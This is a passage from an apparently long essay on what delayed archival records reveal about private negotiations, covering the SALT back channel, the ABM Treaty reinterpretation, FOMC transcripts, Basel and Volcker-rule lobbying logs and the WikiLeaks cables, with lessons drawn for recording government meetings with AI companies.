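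Kissinger had settled the outline with Dobrynin through a back channel, a private negotiation conducted alongside the official one and hidden from some of the officials concerned. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* dates the main proposal to a meeting at the Soviet embassy on 9 January 1971. Nixon and Kissinger did not tell chief American negotiator Smith or the secretaries of state and defence that the talks existed.

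Smith did see a trace of the talks between Kissinger and Dobrynin. In early May his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, began to talk about combining an ABM agreement with a freeze on offensive missiles, first at a dinner and then for five hours on a boat trip. Smith reported this to Washington as a new Soviet proposal, which was a sensible reading, since governments do change their positions. But the idea resembled what Kissinger had put to Dobrynin, and Smith could not have recognised this because he did not know anyone was talking to Dobrynin about SALT. Researchers doing process tracing face the same difficulty when the true explanation is not among those they are considering.

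The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces the angry telephone call that followed on 11 May. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that Semenov was accepting a proposal that Smith "doesn't know about". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make an offer and had only been fishing. Kissinger explained that the government thought it had received a formal Soviet proposal and had to answer it, and that he could not say otherwise "because no one knows I have talked with you". Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* gives a less innocent account of Semenov's behaviour, in which Moscow had told him about the private talks and he was trying to get a better deal from Smith.

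Smith learned of Kissinger's talks with Dobrynin over breakfast in Kissinger's office on 19 May, the day before the announcement. His own note of the meeting is in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Smith thought the result was good but the wording loose, and told Kissinger he could take no responsibility for the drafting. He also asked whether the president had deliberately wanted him out of town. William Rogers, the secretary of state, heard the same day and was very upset, according to the diary of Nixon's chief of staff. Smith's note dates Kissinger's first approach to Dobrynin to 8 January, but the volume's editors found no record of a conversation that day and refer readers to the meeting on the 9th.

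John Newhouse's 1973 book *Cold Dawn* described the outline of the back channel, and Kissinger and Smith later published competing memoirs, but the details took much longer to come out. Nixon had begun recording his conversations in February 1971, and about 100 of those from the first three and a half months deal with SALT in some depth. Garrity and Mahan found that Nixon and his aides spent much time on a cover story to account for the breakthrough. On 26 February Nixon met Rogers for the record and made a vague reference to "writing a letter or something", which he later used to insist that he had consulted Rogers in advance. A historian who knew about the remark but not the tapes could easily have believed him.

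Kissinger's notes of his meetings with Dobrynin became public before Dobrynin's did. In October 2007 the State Department released *Soviet-American Relations*, a volume of 380 documents prepared with the Russian foreign ministry, which prints the two men's accounts side by side. Burr (2007) explains in *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* that Dobrynin's reports are usually fuller because reporting on these meetings was his full-time responsibility, while Kissinger saw Nixon almost every weekday and could brief him aloud. Dobrynin also wrote the only known record of some meetings. In one of them, in February 1972, Kissinger told him what Rogers did and did not know about US-Soviet relations, which Dobrynin described to Moscow as a "unique situation".

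The two accounts sometimes disagree. In July 1971, after his secret trip to Beijing, Kissinger wrote that Dobrynin had asked for a briefing on it. Dobrynin wrote that Kissinger had raised the subject himself and was "impatiently waiting for me to ask many questions". Each man described the other as eager, and it may not be possible to tell which account is right.

In September 1970, the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. According to Kissinger's account, he told Dobrynin that relations had reached a "turning point" and that Moscow must choose between conciliation and confrontation. Dobrynin's account has none of this language. Burr doubts that such a careful reporter would have left it out, and suggests that Kissinger may have added tough words to please Nixon.

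The result of the formula for silence depends heavily on how likely Dobrynin was to report Kissinger's words. Suppose that Kissinger's note alone would make a reader 80% sure that he used those words. If there was a 90% chance that Dobrynin would have reported them, his silence cuts the figure to about 29%. If the chance was 60%, perhaps because he wanted to avoid alarming Moscow, the figure falls only to about 62%.

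Having two sets of notes does not remove the bias that both men shared, since both wanted the back channel to continue and had reason to present it as productive. The State Department editor of the American volume on SALT tried to correct for a different bias, the White House's view of events, by adding as many papers as possible from the arms control agency that Smith directed. The editor describes many of the exchanges between Smith and Kissinger as a dialogue of miscommunication.

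The back channel also affected the agreement. Dobrynin could consult experts in Moscow who knew about the talks, but Kissinger would not consult experts at the State Department. Burr cites Kissinger's early commitment to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze, which caused great complications later.

### A treaty with a secret history

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that are based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In a statement agreed at the same time, the two sides said they would discuss specific limits if anyone created a system that used "other physical principles", such as lasers.

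For 13 years American officials generally told Congress and the public that the ban in Article V of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty covered every kind of technology, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could test a laser weapon in space. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading, under which Article V covered only the technology of 1972, meaning interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The United States could then develop and test newer devices in space, but not deploy them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the text was ambiguous and that the negotiating record supported the broad reading. That record, made up of the memoranda, drafts and cables officials produced while making the treaty, was secret.

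Outsiders could not check the claim directly, but they could read the treaty, the testimony officials had given when the Senate approved it, and the government's later descriptions of what it allowed. Smith and other veterans of the talks publicly rejected the new reading, although Paul Nitze, who had also been on the delegation, supported it. Outsiders could also see a motive. Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, partly in space. According to the National Security Archive, he told a press conference that as the programme progressed, his administration had realised that the narrow reading could interfere with it.

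That remark suggests that the administration began to look for a new interpretation because it needed one, but the interpretation could still have been right, since people with a motive sometimes find real mistakes. The refusal to publish the record was also weak evidence that the interpretation was wrong. An administration with conclusive documents would have wanted to publish them, but governments routinely keep such papers closed to protect later negotiations.

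The administration gave senators access to the record in 1986. Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee and a Democrat with a reputation for supporting defence programmes, read it and reported in speeches in March 1987 that he had found some ambiguity, but also credible evidence that the Soviet side had agreed to ban testing of the newer systems in space. Carl Levin, another Democratic senator who had read the record, also disagreed with Sofaer.

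Sofaer and the senators could reach different conclusions because the record was an American account of long arguments. The American delegation had pushed for a ban on every kind of space-based system, and the Soviet delegation had resisted for some time. Sofaer thought the Soviets had never clearly accepted the ban, while Nunn thought they eventually had. The Soviet notes might have helped settle the question, but the senators did not have them. Soviet officials publicly supported the narrow reading in 1985, when they had an obvious interest in stopping Reagan's programme.

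Nunn's speeches came about 17 months after the administration's announcement, a far shorter delay than with the Jupiters. The delay was shorter because people with an independent political base and a reason to look for errors got to read the papers while the policy was still in dispute. Congress then used its control of funding to hold the tests to the narrow reading. The Clinton administration formally restored that reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

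### Do open archives end arguments?

The dispute over Franklin Roosevelt and Pearl Harbor suggests that archives often do not settle disagreements. Darnton examines a debate among three political scientists about the months before Japan attacked in December 1941. Marc Trachtenberg and John Schuessler argue that Roosevelt thought war with Germany was necessary and deliberately raised tension with Japan and Germany because the public would not otherwise have supported entering the war. Dan Reiter argues that Roosevelt was trying to deter Japan and avoid naval incidents in the Atlantic, and that he stayed within the limits of public opinion.

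All three cite documents, and their best quotations contradict each other. Darnton complains that none of them explains why they consulted those documents and not others. The three cite four boxes from one series of Roosevelt's papers, which has 174 boxes and is entirely online. The historian Robert Dallek used about 24 of those boxes. All three rely on a State Department collection about Japan published in 1943, during the war. None of the three cites a later State Department volume for 1941, which has 922 pages on East Asia.

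The three scholars also disagree about what Roosevelt told Winston Churchill when the two leaders met off Newfoundland in August 1941. At least thirty people were there, but none of the four Americans whose diaries the scholars cite was among them. The argument depends mainly on what Churchill reported after returning to Britain, and he had good reason to make Roosevelt sound eager for war.

Darnton traces some of the competing claims about Atlantic naval policy to a single chapter in German by the historian Jürgen Rohwer. The chapter quotes American documents without saying where they are. Several citations that look independent may therefore rest on one chapter that readers cannot easily check.

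Darnton proposes eight guidelines for researchers who use documents to test an explanation:

1. List the boxes and folders you examined, including those that proved useless.
2. Say where each document is, and whether you read it online or in the archive.
3. Explain why you looked at these sources and not others.
4. Look where earlier scholars found their best evidence, particularly if you disagree with them.
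5. Look for material nobody has used, with a stated reason for expecting something there.
6. Work out from how the decision was made whose files should contain the answer.
7. Say which step of the argument each document supports, and do not make one document support them all.
8. When a document seems decisive, read what surrounds it, such as drafts, replies and the author's letters to other people.

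Darnton tried the guidelines on one folder that all three scholars had cited, the 1941 correspondence between Roosevelt and Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior. On 23 June, the day after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Ickes wrote that cutting off oil to Japan might make it "not only possible but easy" to enter the war. Schuessler treats this letter as important evidence of deception.

The letter is much less impressive when read with the rest of the folder. Roosevelt replied by asking whether Ickes would still favour an embargo if it caused Japan to attack Russia or the Dutch East Indies, then rebuked him for straying into foreign policy. Within a week Ickes had offered to give up his role overseeing oil supplies. Most of his other letters concern feuds over matters like parking on the National Mall and an imagined State Department attempt to encroach on his authority. On 1 July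 Roosevelt told him that it was "terribly important" to help keep peace in the Pacific.

Darnton concludes that the folder is fairly strong evidence against the deception argument. It does show that Ickes was not directing a plot, but Roosevelt's remark about peace is weaker evidence, because a president hiding a plan to provoke Japan would probably have said the same to a quarrelsome colleague outside his inner circle. Darnton accepts that one folder cannot settle the debate and that the Interior Department was a doubtful place to look.

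The guidelines would make such disputes easier to judge, and the first three take little effort. They would have helped less in the ABM dispute, where both sides had the same record and disagreed about what it meant. Schuessler and Reiter both hope that future releases will settle a similar argument about whether President George W. Bush deceived the public over Iraq in 2003. Darnton is sceptical, because scholars still disagree about 1941 even though millions of pages are available.

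### What stayed hidden longest

| Hidden fact | Date | First public sign | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger's private SALT talks | 1971 | 1973 | 1970s memoirs, then both sides' notes in 2007 |
| What the ABM negotiators had agreed about new technology | 1972 | 1985 | Senators' reading in 1987, still disputed |
| The private promise about the Jupiters | 1962 | 1969 | Sorensen in 1989, Dobrynin's cable by 1994 |
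| Soviet short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba | 1962 | 1992 | Soviet documents in the 1990s |
| Roosevelt's intentions towards Japan | 1941 | 1940s | None that both sides accept |

The texts of the agreements became public almost at once, followed by facts that brought somebody credit. Nixon badly wanted recognition for SALT, and once the agreements were signed, he and Kissinger had little to lose by revealing their role. The promise to remove the Jupiter missiles stayed secret longer because it was a concession made without an ally's knowledge, and everyone who knew about it would have looked worse if it had come out. Kennedy also left the offer out of his formal letter and had his brother deliver it orally. Information about the Soviet warheads took longest to become public because only the Soviets had the records.

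Opening archives helps less in establishing motives, because people often have several. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article on the ABM Treaty, argues that the Nixon administration's negotiation served three aims. Some supporters wanted fewer weapons, others wanted a stable balance in which neither side gained by striking first, and others wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. A complete archive might show all three groups supporting the treaty for different reasons.

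## What did the delayed records of financial regulators show?

Most of Kennedy's advisers did not know that he was taping them, so they were not speaking for the historical record. Similarly, from 1976 to 1993, most of the officials who set American interest rates did not know that their staff kept nearly verbatim transcripts of their meetings. Once they found out, they had to assume that the public would eventually read whatever they said. Researchers can therefore compare how the same people talked before and after they found out, which is not possible with the arms-control archives.

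The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, meets in private eight times a year. The seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks all join the discussion, but only 12 of the 19 vote at any one time.

### Four locked drawers

The committee used to keep a detailed account of who argued what at each meeting, and by the mid-1960s it released these accounts after about five years. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, explains how this ended. In 1975 a law student sued for faster access and won in two courts. Arthur Burns, the chairman, feared that releasing even a trimmed version would bring more lawsuits, and in 1976 the committee stopped producing the detailed account. Its replacement used phrases such as "a number of members felt" and was 31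 pages long for the January 1977 meeting, compared with 123 pages for a meeting a year earlier. Paul Volcker, who later became chairman, warned colleagues that people might accuse them of hiding more than they revealed. The committee eventually won the case but did not bring back the detailed account.

Staff still taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and typed up the tapes before recording over them. Burns thought the committee might one day have to recreate the detailed accounts, so he told staff to keep the transcripts. Stephen Axilrod, a senior official until 1986, later tried to get approval to destroy the transcripts, but nobody would give it, partly because of the publicity about Nixon's tapes.

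In 1975, Burns wrote to a congressman that staff routinely disposed of the transcripts, according to Federal Reserve History. That was probably true at the time, but the oldest surviving transcript dates from March 1976, so a researcher who relied on his letter after that would have been wrong.

In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, the chairman of the House Banking Committee and a fierce critic of the Federal Reserve, demanded fuller records. Alan Greenspan, who by then chaired the FOMC, mentioned the old material to its members on a conference call on 5 October, but nobody took it up. They understood what he meant on a second call, on 15 October. Four days later, Greenspan told Gonzalez's committee about the transcripts in his opening testimony. The congressmen asked mainly about the tapes, and he answered truthfully that staff recorded over them. The Wall Street Journal mentioned the transcripts near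 the end of a story on page 16. They became front-page news a week after the testimony, once a newsletter had reported on 22 October that a nearly complete set existed and Gonzalez had opened an inquiry.

In November the committee agreed to release the existing transcripts once they were five years old. Greenspan and others thought this was the longest delay that the Justice Department would defend against freedom-of-information requests. The committee's lawyer had looked into destroying the transcripts and keeping only summaries, but the Federal Records Act covered them, and the National Archives had strong reservations. Members also discussed switching off the tape recorder, but Greenspan thought doing so then would look bad. In 1995 the committee formally extended the five-year rule to future meetings. Because the Federal Reserve releases a whole year of transcripts at once, the wait can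 be closer to six years.

People also disagreed about what the call of 15 October showed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fed's Secretive Decisions Need `Sunshine'* reported that some Reserve Bank presidents had advised "stonewalling" because they had already given Congress written statements denying that transcripts existed. The call was also taped, and congressional staff from both parties listened to it. Gonzalez quoted it as proof of a plan to mislead Congress. Edward Boehne, a committee member, thought the same tape showed that there was no conspiracy. Todd agrees with Boehne, though he was writing for one of the Reserve Banks. But his account confirms that one president had to rewrite his testimony after the call, which fits the newspaper's report that written statements were already wrong.

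### Disagreement that votes did not show

The published votes understated disagreement on the Federal Open Market Committee. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Nonvoting members disagreed aloud 19.3% of the time. The gap between voting members' spoken and official disagreement is probably larger than these figures suggest, because an official dissent could also concern the "bias", the committee's signal about its next move. Voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposed bias 19.1% of the time.

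Meade suggests that members who objected and then voted yes may have thought the disagreement was too small for a public dissent, or may have wanted to support a chairman who had to defend the decision in Congress. Some may have been trying to influence the next meeting.

These percentages are corrections. Meade's original article gave 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters, and she replaced those figures after two other economists, Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni, alerted her to the mistake. The overall rate fell from about 30% to about 15%, although the transcripts had not changed. Calculating the rates required classifying about 1,200 statements, and other researchers could find the error only because they could work from the same transcripts.

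Transcripts also help to explain why members disagreed. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) summarises research which found that members who seemed to differ in how much inflation they would tolerate often differed in how many jobs they believed would be lost by reducing it. The research also found that decisions followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's.

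### What changed after 1993

The discovery of the transcripts created a natural experiment, in which outside events change conditions for some people or periods much as a researcher might have done deliberately. Congress forced the change on the committee, and most members did not expect it. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used Meade's record of spoken disagreement to compare the years before and after the discovery.

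Members were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts. Meade and Stasavage found no such change in votes, which the committee had published throughout. That is what we would expect if the prospect of publication caused the change in speech. Members also became less likely to say one thing and vote another once outsiders could compare the two.

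This is fairly good evidence that expected publication affected what members said. But comparing two periods can't rule out the effects of other changes between them, such as in the economy or in the fashion for more technical discussion among central bankers. Meade and Stasavage also suggest that Greenspan's views may have come to dominate policy as a result, but that is harder to show because the chair's preference has usually prevailed anyway.

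In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to separate two effects that economic theory predicts. People who expect an audience to judge them may prepare more thoroughly ("discipline"), and they may also avoid standing out ("conformity").

Hansen and colleagues treated the two main parts of a meeting separately. In the discussion of the economy, members presented views they had prepared for weeks. In the discussion of policy, Greenspan proposed a rate and the others responded, so they had less time to prepare and were more tempted to agree with him. Hansen and colleagues counted words, questions and numbers. They also used a statistical method that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together, which let them measure, for example, how much of a member's speech concerned data.

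On average, members began speaking about 30% more words in the policy discussion and using 45% more numbers, but they made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. This looks like people reading from prepared texts. Part of the drop in statements could be an artefact of editing, though. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page, its staff lightly edited speakers' words from 1994, which might have removed short interruptions.

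Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with one another. Someone new to the Federal Reserve has a reputation to build and should react more strongly to publication than someone with decades of service. This comparison removes effects shared by everyone at a meeting, such as those of a recession or a new editing policy. They followed the 19 members who were serving in late 1993, using data from 1989 to 1997. As a check, they repeated the analysis on earlier meetings as if the change had come in October 1990.

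The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the change. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Measure | Economy, real change | Economy, pretended change | Policy, real change | Policy, pretended change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48%* | +48% | +78%* | −27% |
| Time spent on data | +24%* | −18% | +6% | 0% |
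| Statements made | −6% | −22% | −34%* | −19% |
| Questions asked | −3% | −27% | −52%* | −24% |
| Probability of not disagreeing | Not measured | Not measured | +3.5%* | 0% |

Both effects seem to be present. Newcomers brought more data, and in the policy discussion they spoke up less often and asked far fewer questions. The rise in numbers used when discussing the economy was just as large in the check on earlier meetings, which tested a pretended change. Hansen and colleagues attribute the rise in the check to chance, because the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. The time spent on data and the numbers used in the policy discussion are better evidence of preparation, since neither rose in the check.

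Hansen and colleagues' estimates imply that a newcomer's probability of disagreeing fell by about three percentage points relative to a veteran's, from roughly 14%, a drop of about a fifth. They inferred this probability from the topics each member discussed. When they used the hand-coded record of disagreement instead, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The evidence that newcomers took less part in the debate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hid their dissent.

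Hansen and colleagues also tried to work out whether the gain from preparation or the loss from conformity was larger. They measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what others talked about later, using a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. Newcomers gained influence by this measure, including over Greenspan, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain was probably at least as large as the loss. They acknowledge that this does not show that monetary policy improved.

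### Why the later transcripts reveal less

For a historian, whether the transcripts still show what members thought matters more than whether the committee became better at its job. Before 1976, members expected detailed accounts with their names attached to come out after about five years. From 1976 to 1993, most of them didn't expect such accounts to be released, and after that they expected every word to be read. The transcripts from the middle period exist because almost nobody in the room knew about them, and they are probably the most candid that the Federal Reserve will ever release.

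A promise to publish records later therefore affects what people say, and so what evidence there is to record. In the earlier example of a ministry's minutes, evidence was lost when officials failed to write, keep or release them. The FOMC recorded and released nearly everything after 1993, but its archive is still selective because members left things unsaid.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a member disagrees with the chair, and that a member who disagrees would say so 80% of the time in private. If the member raises no objection in a private meeting, the probability of hidden disagreement falls to about 5%. If members who expect publication voice their disagreement only half the time, that probability is about 11%. These figures are invented, but they show why silence in 2000, when members expected publication, is weaker evidence of agreement than silence in 1990, when they did not.

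Publication can also move debate out of the recorded meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. No transcript covers those visits. They do not seem to explain what Hansen and colleagues found, because the results became stronger when they looked only at the Reserve Bank presidents, whom Greenspan did not visit in this way. But anyone using the transcripts to learn how a governor made up their mind may be seeing only the end of the discussion. The records of some early conference calls are also partial or missing.

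The Bank of England's rate-setters had fallen into the habit of debating freely on the first day of a meeting and reading prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank compromised by committing to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, and none of the first. Hansen and colleagues think this gets the benefit of preparation without making the debate sterile. It may well produce better decisions, but historians will have no transcript of the debate that led to the statements.

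### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is closer to international talks on AI than the FOMC, which sets a single interest rate target for one country. The central banks of ten leading economies set up the committee at the end of 1974, after the collapse of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. Its members, who are central bankers and supervisors, meet privately in Switzerland to agree on common standards. The committee can't enforce these standards, so they take effect only when governments write them into their own rules.

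The economist Charles Goodhart, a former adviser at the Bank of England, got special access to the committee's archive for his 2011 history, which covers the years up to 1997 and also draws on interviews with participants. Outsiders knew the early committee mainly for its 1988 accord, which required international banks to hold capital (shareholders' money and similar funds that can absorb losses) worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Goodhart also describes a long effort in the 1980s to agree on standards for liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank needs when depositors withdraw their money.

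That effort failed, so outsiders never got a text to read. The committee did not issue global liquidity standards until 2010, after many banks had run short of cash in the financial crisis. Supervisors on the early committee had worked on the problem for years without agreeing, but someone who read only its publications might have thought they had overlooked it. An abandoned negotiation usually leaves nothing to publish, so outsiders could have learned about this one only from the participants or their papers.

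The committee's papers are a weaker guide to the influence of banks, because they record what supervisors told one another. A bank that wanted a softer rule could lobby its own supervisor in London or New York, and the archive in Basel might show only a change in the British or American position.

In 2012 the political scientist Kevin Young studied lobbying over Basel II, which the committee negotiated from the late 1990s until 2004 to replace the 1988 accord. Using documents and interviews with regulators and lobbyists, he found that banks had extraordinary access but that access did not reliably produce influence, although many scholars believed that large banks had captured the process. Regulators granted some of the banks' requests and refused others after hearing them out.

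The committee's published drafts show the same mixture. Large banks wanted to use their own statistical models to decide how much capital to hold against loans. The committee let approved banks use their own estimates of how likely a borrower was to default, but rejected models of how losses across a portfolio would move together. Many banks also opposed a new capital charge for operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, errors and failed systems. The committee kept the charge but reduced its target from 20% of a bank's minimum capital to 12%.

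Interviews were useful because a draft can show that a number fell from 20 to 12 but not why. Regulators may have given way, or they may have calculated that the first figure was too high. A participant can say which argument persuaded the meeting. But regulators have a reason to deny that banks captured them, so lobbyists' accounts of their own failures, which go against their interest, deserve more weight. Researchers can then use documents to check whether a request came before the change attributed to it.

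Neither study directly tests the other, because Goodhart's history stops about where Young's negotiation begins. Scholars still disagree about Basel II. In the same year as Young's article, Ranjit Lall argued that large banks had shaped the accord by reaching regulators before anyone else. Young and Lall could both be right about different parts of the accord. An early request may affect the first draft, and a study that counts which later requests regulators granted or refused would tend to miss that.

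### The Volcker rule meetings

The Volcker rule, part of the 2010 Dodd–Frank Act, bars banks from trading for their own profit, with some exceptions. Congress left several agencies to define the exceptions, and a lot of money depended on the details. By law, US agencies must consider public comments on a proposed rule, but outsiders normally learn little about the months before the proposal. After Dodd–Frank, agencies chose to publish logs of their meetings with outside groups.

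The law professor Kimberly Krawiec used these logs in a 2013 article, along with about 8,000 comment letters sent to a council of regulators that had to study the rule first. Most of the letters came from ordinary citizens who wanted a strict rule, and more than four in five were copies of a form letter. The logs show who met with the agencies before they published their proposal in October 2011.

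| Type of participant | Share of logged meetings |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial firms, their trade associations and their law firms | About 93% |
| Public interest, labour, advocacy and research groups, and everyone else | About 7% |

A researcher with only the letters or only the logs would have misjudged who the agencies were hearing from, because the letters came mostly from citizens and the logs listed almost entirely banks. Krawiec's comparison suggests that the letters were a poor guide to who had the agencies' attention. Banks also wrote detailed letters on technical points, which officials drafting a rule could use more easily than form letters.

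The logs typically give a date, the names of those present and a brief description of the subject, so they show who had access but very little about what was said. A bank might meet an agency ten times because its arguments were working, or because they were failing and it kept trying. Ten meetings are about equally likely in either case, so the count provides almost no evidence of influence. The logs are much better evidence for the smaller claim that officials heard the industry's objections in more detail than anyone else's.

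One exception in the rule changed for a reason that the logs would not record. JPMorgan wanted banks to be able to hedge the risks of a whole portfolio at once, rather than offsetting particular risks. According to press reports, its executives had made this case to regulators in person, and the 2011 proposal allowed such hedging. In May 2012 the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion, which later grew to more than $6 billion, on trades it had described as this kind of hedge. The final rule, in December 2013, tightened the exception to exclude such trades. Anyone who matched the meetings to the 2011 draft would have concluded that lobbying worked, but the bank lost the point after its trading loss.

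### What carries over to AI policy

Expecting publication would probably change what people say in AI meetings too. If a government testing body promised to publish transcripts of its meetings with AI developers after five years, company staff would have more reason to be guarded than FOMC members did, because they would also worry about lawsuits and competitors. They might well bring better evidence and make fewer admissions. A researcher reading those transcripts later should treat them more like the FOMC's transcripts from 2000, when members expected publication, than those from 1990.

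The failed liquidity standard is also a useful precedent for AI policy. Outsiders can read the texts that governments and companies agreed on, but they may assume that nobody raised the missing subjects, when some of those subjects may have taken up most of the meeting.

Other features of financial regulation are harder to find in AI policy. The FOMC meets on a fixed schedule and sets a target interest rate, so Meade could compare each member's stated preference with the chair's proposal more than a thousand times. Talks about AI models cover different questions from month to month, so even a complete transcript would be much harder to turn into a measure of disagreement.

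Bank supervisors also routinely keep minutes, and they have a legal mandate to inspect banks and demand documents, so a bank that dislikes note-taking cannot refuse to meet them. Much of the contact between government and AI companies in the United States is voluntary, so a company can make confidentiality a condition of taking part, and an official who needs its cooperation may agree to keep the notes short. The EU's AI Office is closer to a bank supervisor because it has powers under the AI Act. The Danish ministry that kept no minutes of its meetings with technology companies is at the other extreme.

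The FOMC transcripts survived partly because federal law protected them once people knew they existed. That law also covers any records a government agency makes of a meeting with an AI company, but not the company's own notes.

Meeting logs are the easiest of these practices to copy, since they need no transcripts and reveal few secrets. They would be far more useful than the Volcker logs if officials also recorded which provision each visitor wanted changed, and how. Researchers could then compare the requests with the final rule. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed about regulatory capture in AI policy had to rely on impressions instead of such comparisons.

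## How far can leaks, court exhibits and information requests be trusted?

Internal documents on AI policy usually come out a few at a time, because an insider leaks them, a journalist requests them under a freedom-of-information law, or a lawyer files them in court. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, releases its transcripts a whole year at a time, so nobody can hold back one embarrassing meeting. For a researcher studying private negotiations, the most useful part of a document's provenance (who made it, who has held it since, and how it became public) is who picked it out from the rest.

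| Route | Who chooses what comes out | What discourages forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The leaker, then the editor or website that publishes it | Very little, unless someone can compare another copy |
| Information request | The requester picks the question, and officials search, redact and refuse | Officials are releasing their own files |
| Court exhibit | Each side's lawyers | The opponent often has the original |
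| Securities filing | The company, within rules on what investors must know | Investors and regulators can sue over false statements |

### How much leaked in 2010?

In 2010 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, began releasing more than 250,000 cables between the US State Department and its embassies. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had copied them. Nobody outside the government knew what share of all cables this was. Gill and Spirling (2015), in *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure*, estimated the share from their serial numbers.

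Statisticians call this the German tank problem, because Allied analysts in the Second World War used the serial numbers on captured tanks to estimate how many Germany was building. If the numbers that turn up are a random sample from 1 to an unknown total, the gap above the highest one should be about as large as the average gap between the others. With k numbers, the highest of which is m, the best estimate of the total is

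m + m/k − 1

Suppose five of an embassy's cables from one year leaked, and the highest cable number among them is 388. The estimated total is 388 + 388/5 − 1, or about 465 cables, so roughly 1% leaked. Gill and Spirling tried three estimators of this kind, which gave very similar answers, and a regression that also used the dates. They concluded that about 5% of all cables from the period had leaked, which implies a total of around five million, and that the share varied considerably between embassies and years.

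The serial numbers show how many cables are missing but not what was in them. *Dimensions of Diplomacy* (Gill and Spirling, 2014), an earlier working paper, counted the classification labels on the roughly 164,000 leaked cables from 2005 onwards. About 6% were Secret, 53% Confidential and 41% Unclassified. None was Top Secret, because Manning had taken them from a shared database on a network that carried nothing above Secret. The database also held only cables that officials had marked for wide distribution.

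Finding nothing about a negotiation in the leaked cables is evidence that it didn't happen only if cables about it could have leaked. If a negotiation produced 20 cables and each had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaked is 64%, so finding none would be evidence that the talks did not happen. If officials kept all 20 off the shared network, the chance is close to zero, and finding none means nothing. A leak of State Department cables in 1971 would have missed Kissinger's arms talks with Dobrynin because the department did not know about them.

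The working paper also offers some evidence on why officials keep documents secret. Gill and Spirling paired restricted and unrestricted cables from the same embassy with identical subject labels, then looked for words that distinguished them. The restricted cables differed mainly in that they dealt with meetings with foreign officials and what those officials had said in private. Diplomats apparently protect confidential conversations routinely, whatever the subject. If ministries treat meetings with AI companies the same way, an official's refusal to release the minutes is only weak evidence that something remarkable happened.

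### What scholars did with the cables

Darnton (2021), in *The Provenance Problem*, searched 20 leading journals for articles from 2010 to 2020 that mentioned "WikiLeaks" or "cable", to see how political scientists had used leaked material. Many of the 565 results had nothing to do with leaks, but 116 cited leaked documents directly and another 52 relied on someone else's account of them. All 20 journals had published at least one article that cited leaks directly.

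Darnton could identify specific US diplomatic cables cited in 60 of the peer-reviewed articles. Half of these articles cited a single cable and eight cited two, while the 12 that cited the most cited more cables than the other 48 combined. One cable can prove a narrow point, such as that an ambassador met a minister on a certain day. But readers can't judge one document out of 250,000 without knowing how the scholar found it.

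Darnton found 64 peer-reviewed articles that appeared to use leaked cables. In 37 of them, readers could learn that a source was leaked only by checking the notes, references or appendices. Only three of the 64 gave a cable's sender, recipient and location. None mentioned that using the cables might be illegal or expressed any ethical reservation.

Darnton proposes eight criteria for deciding whether to use documents that their owners did not agree to release:

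1. Data richness: do they answer the question better than open sources would?
2. Data reliability: are they genuine, and what did the leaker leave out?
3. Legality: does using them break the law or reward someone who did?
4. National security: could publishing or combining them do further damage?
5. Public interest: is the benefit to the public large enough to justify the harm?
6. Policy relevance: will officials be able to read and discuss the research?
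7. Protection of human subjects: could it hurt people whom the documents name?
8. Reflexivity: has the researcher been open about their own values and loyalties?

Only the first two of Darnton's eight criteria are mainly about evidence. Darnton concludes that the hazards of using leaked documents generally outweigh the benefits, and advises researchers to leave them out when in doubt. The article says researchers may cite news stories based on leaks, because editors have already weighed the public interest, but should normally avoid the documents themselves. Darnton follows the last criterion by disclosing that he once held a security clearance and that government training helped to prompt the article.

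A conscientious leaker may withhold the documents that a student of negotiations most wants. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, but held back the volumes on peace talks with North Vietnam because he did not want to disrupt diplomacy. The public could therefore read how the United States had entered the war but not how it had privately tried to end it. Someone who had only the leak might think the talks had hardly mattered.

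### The case for using leaks

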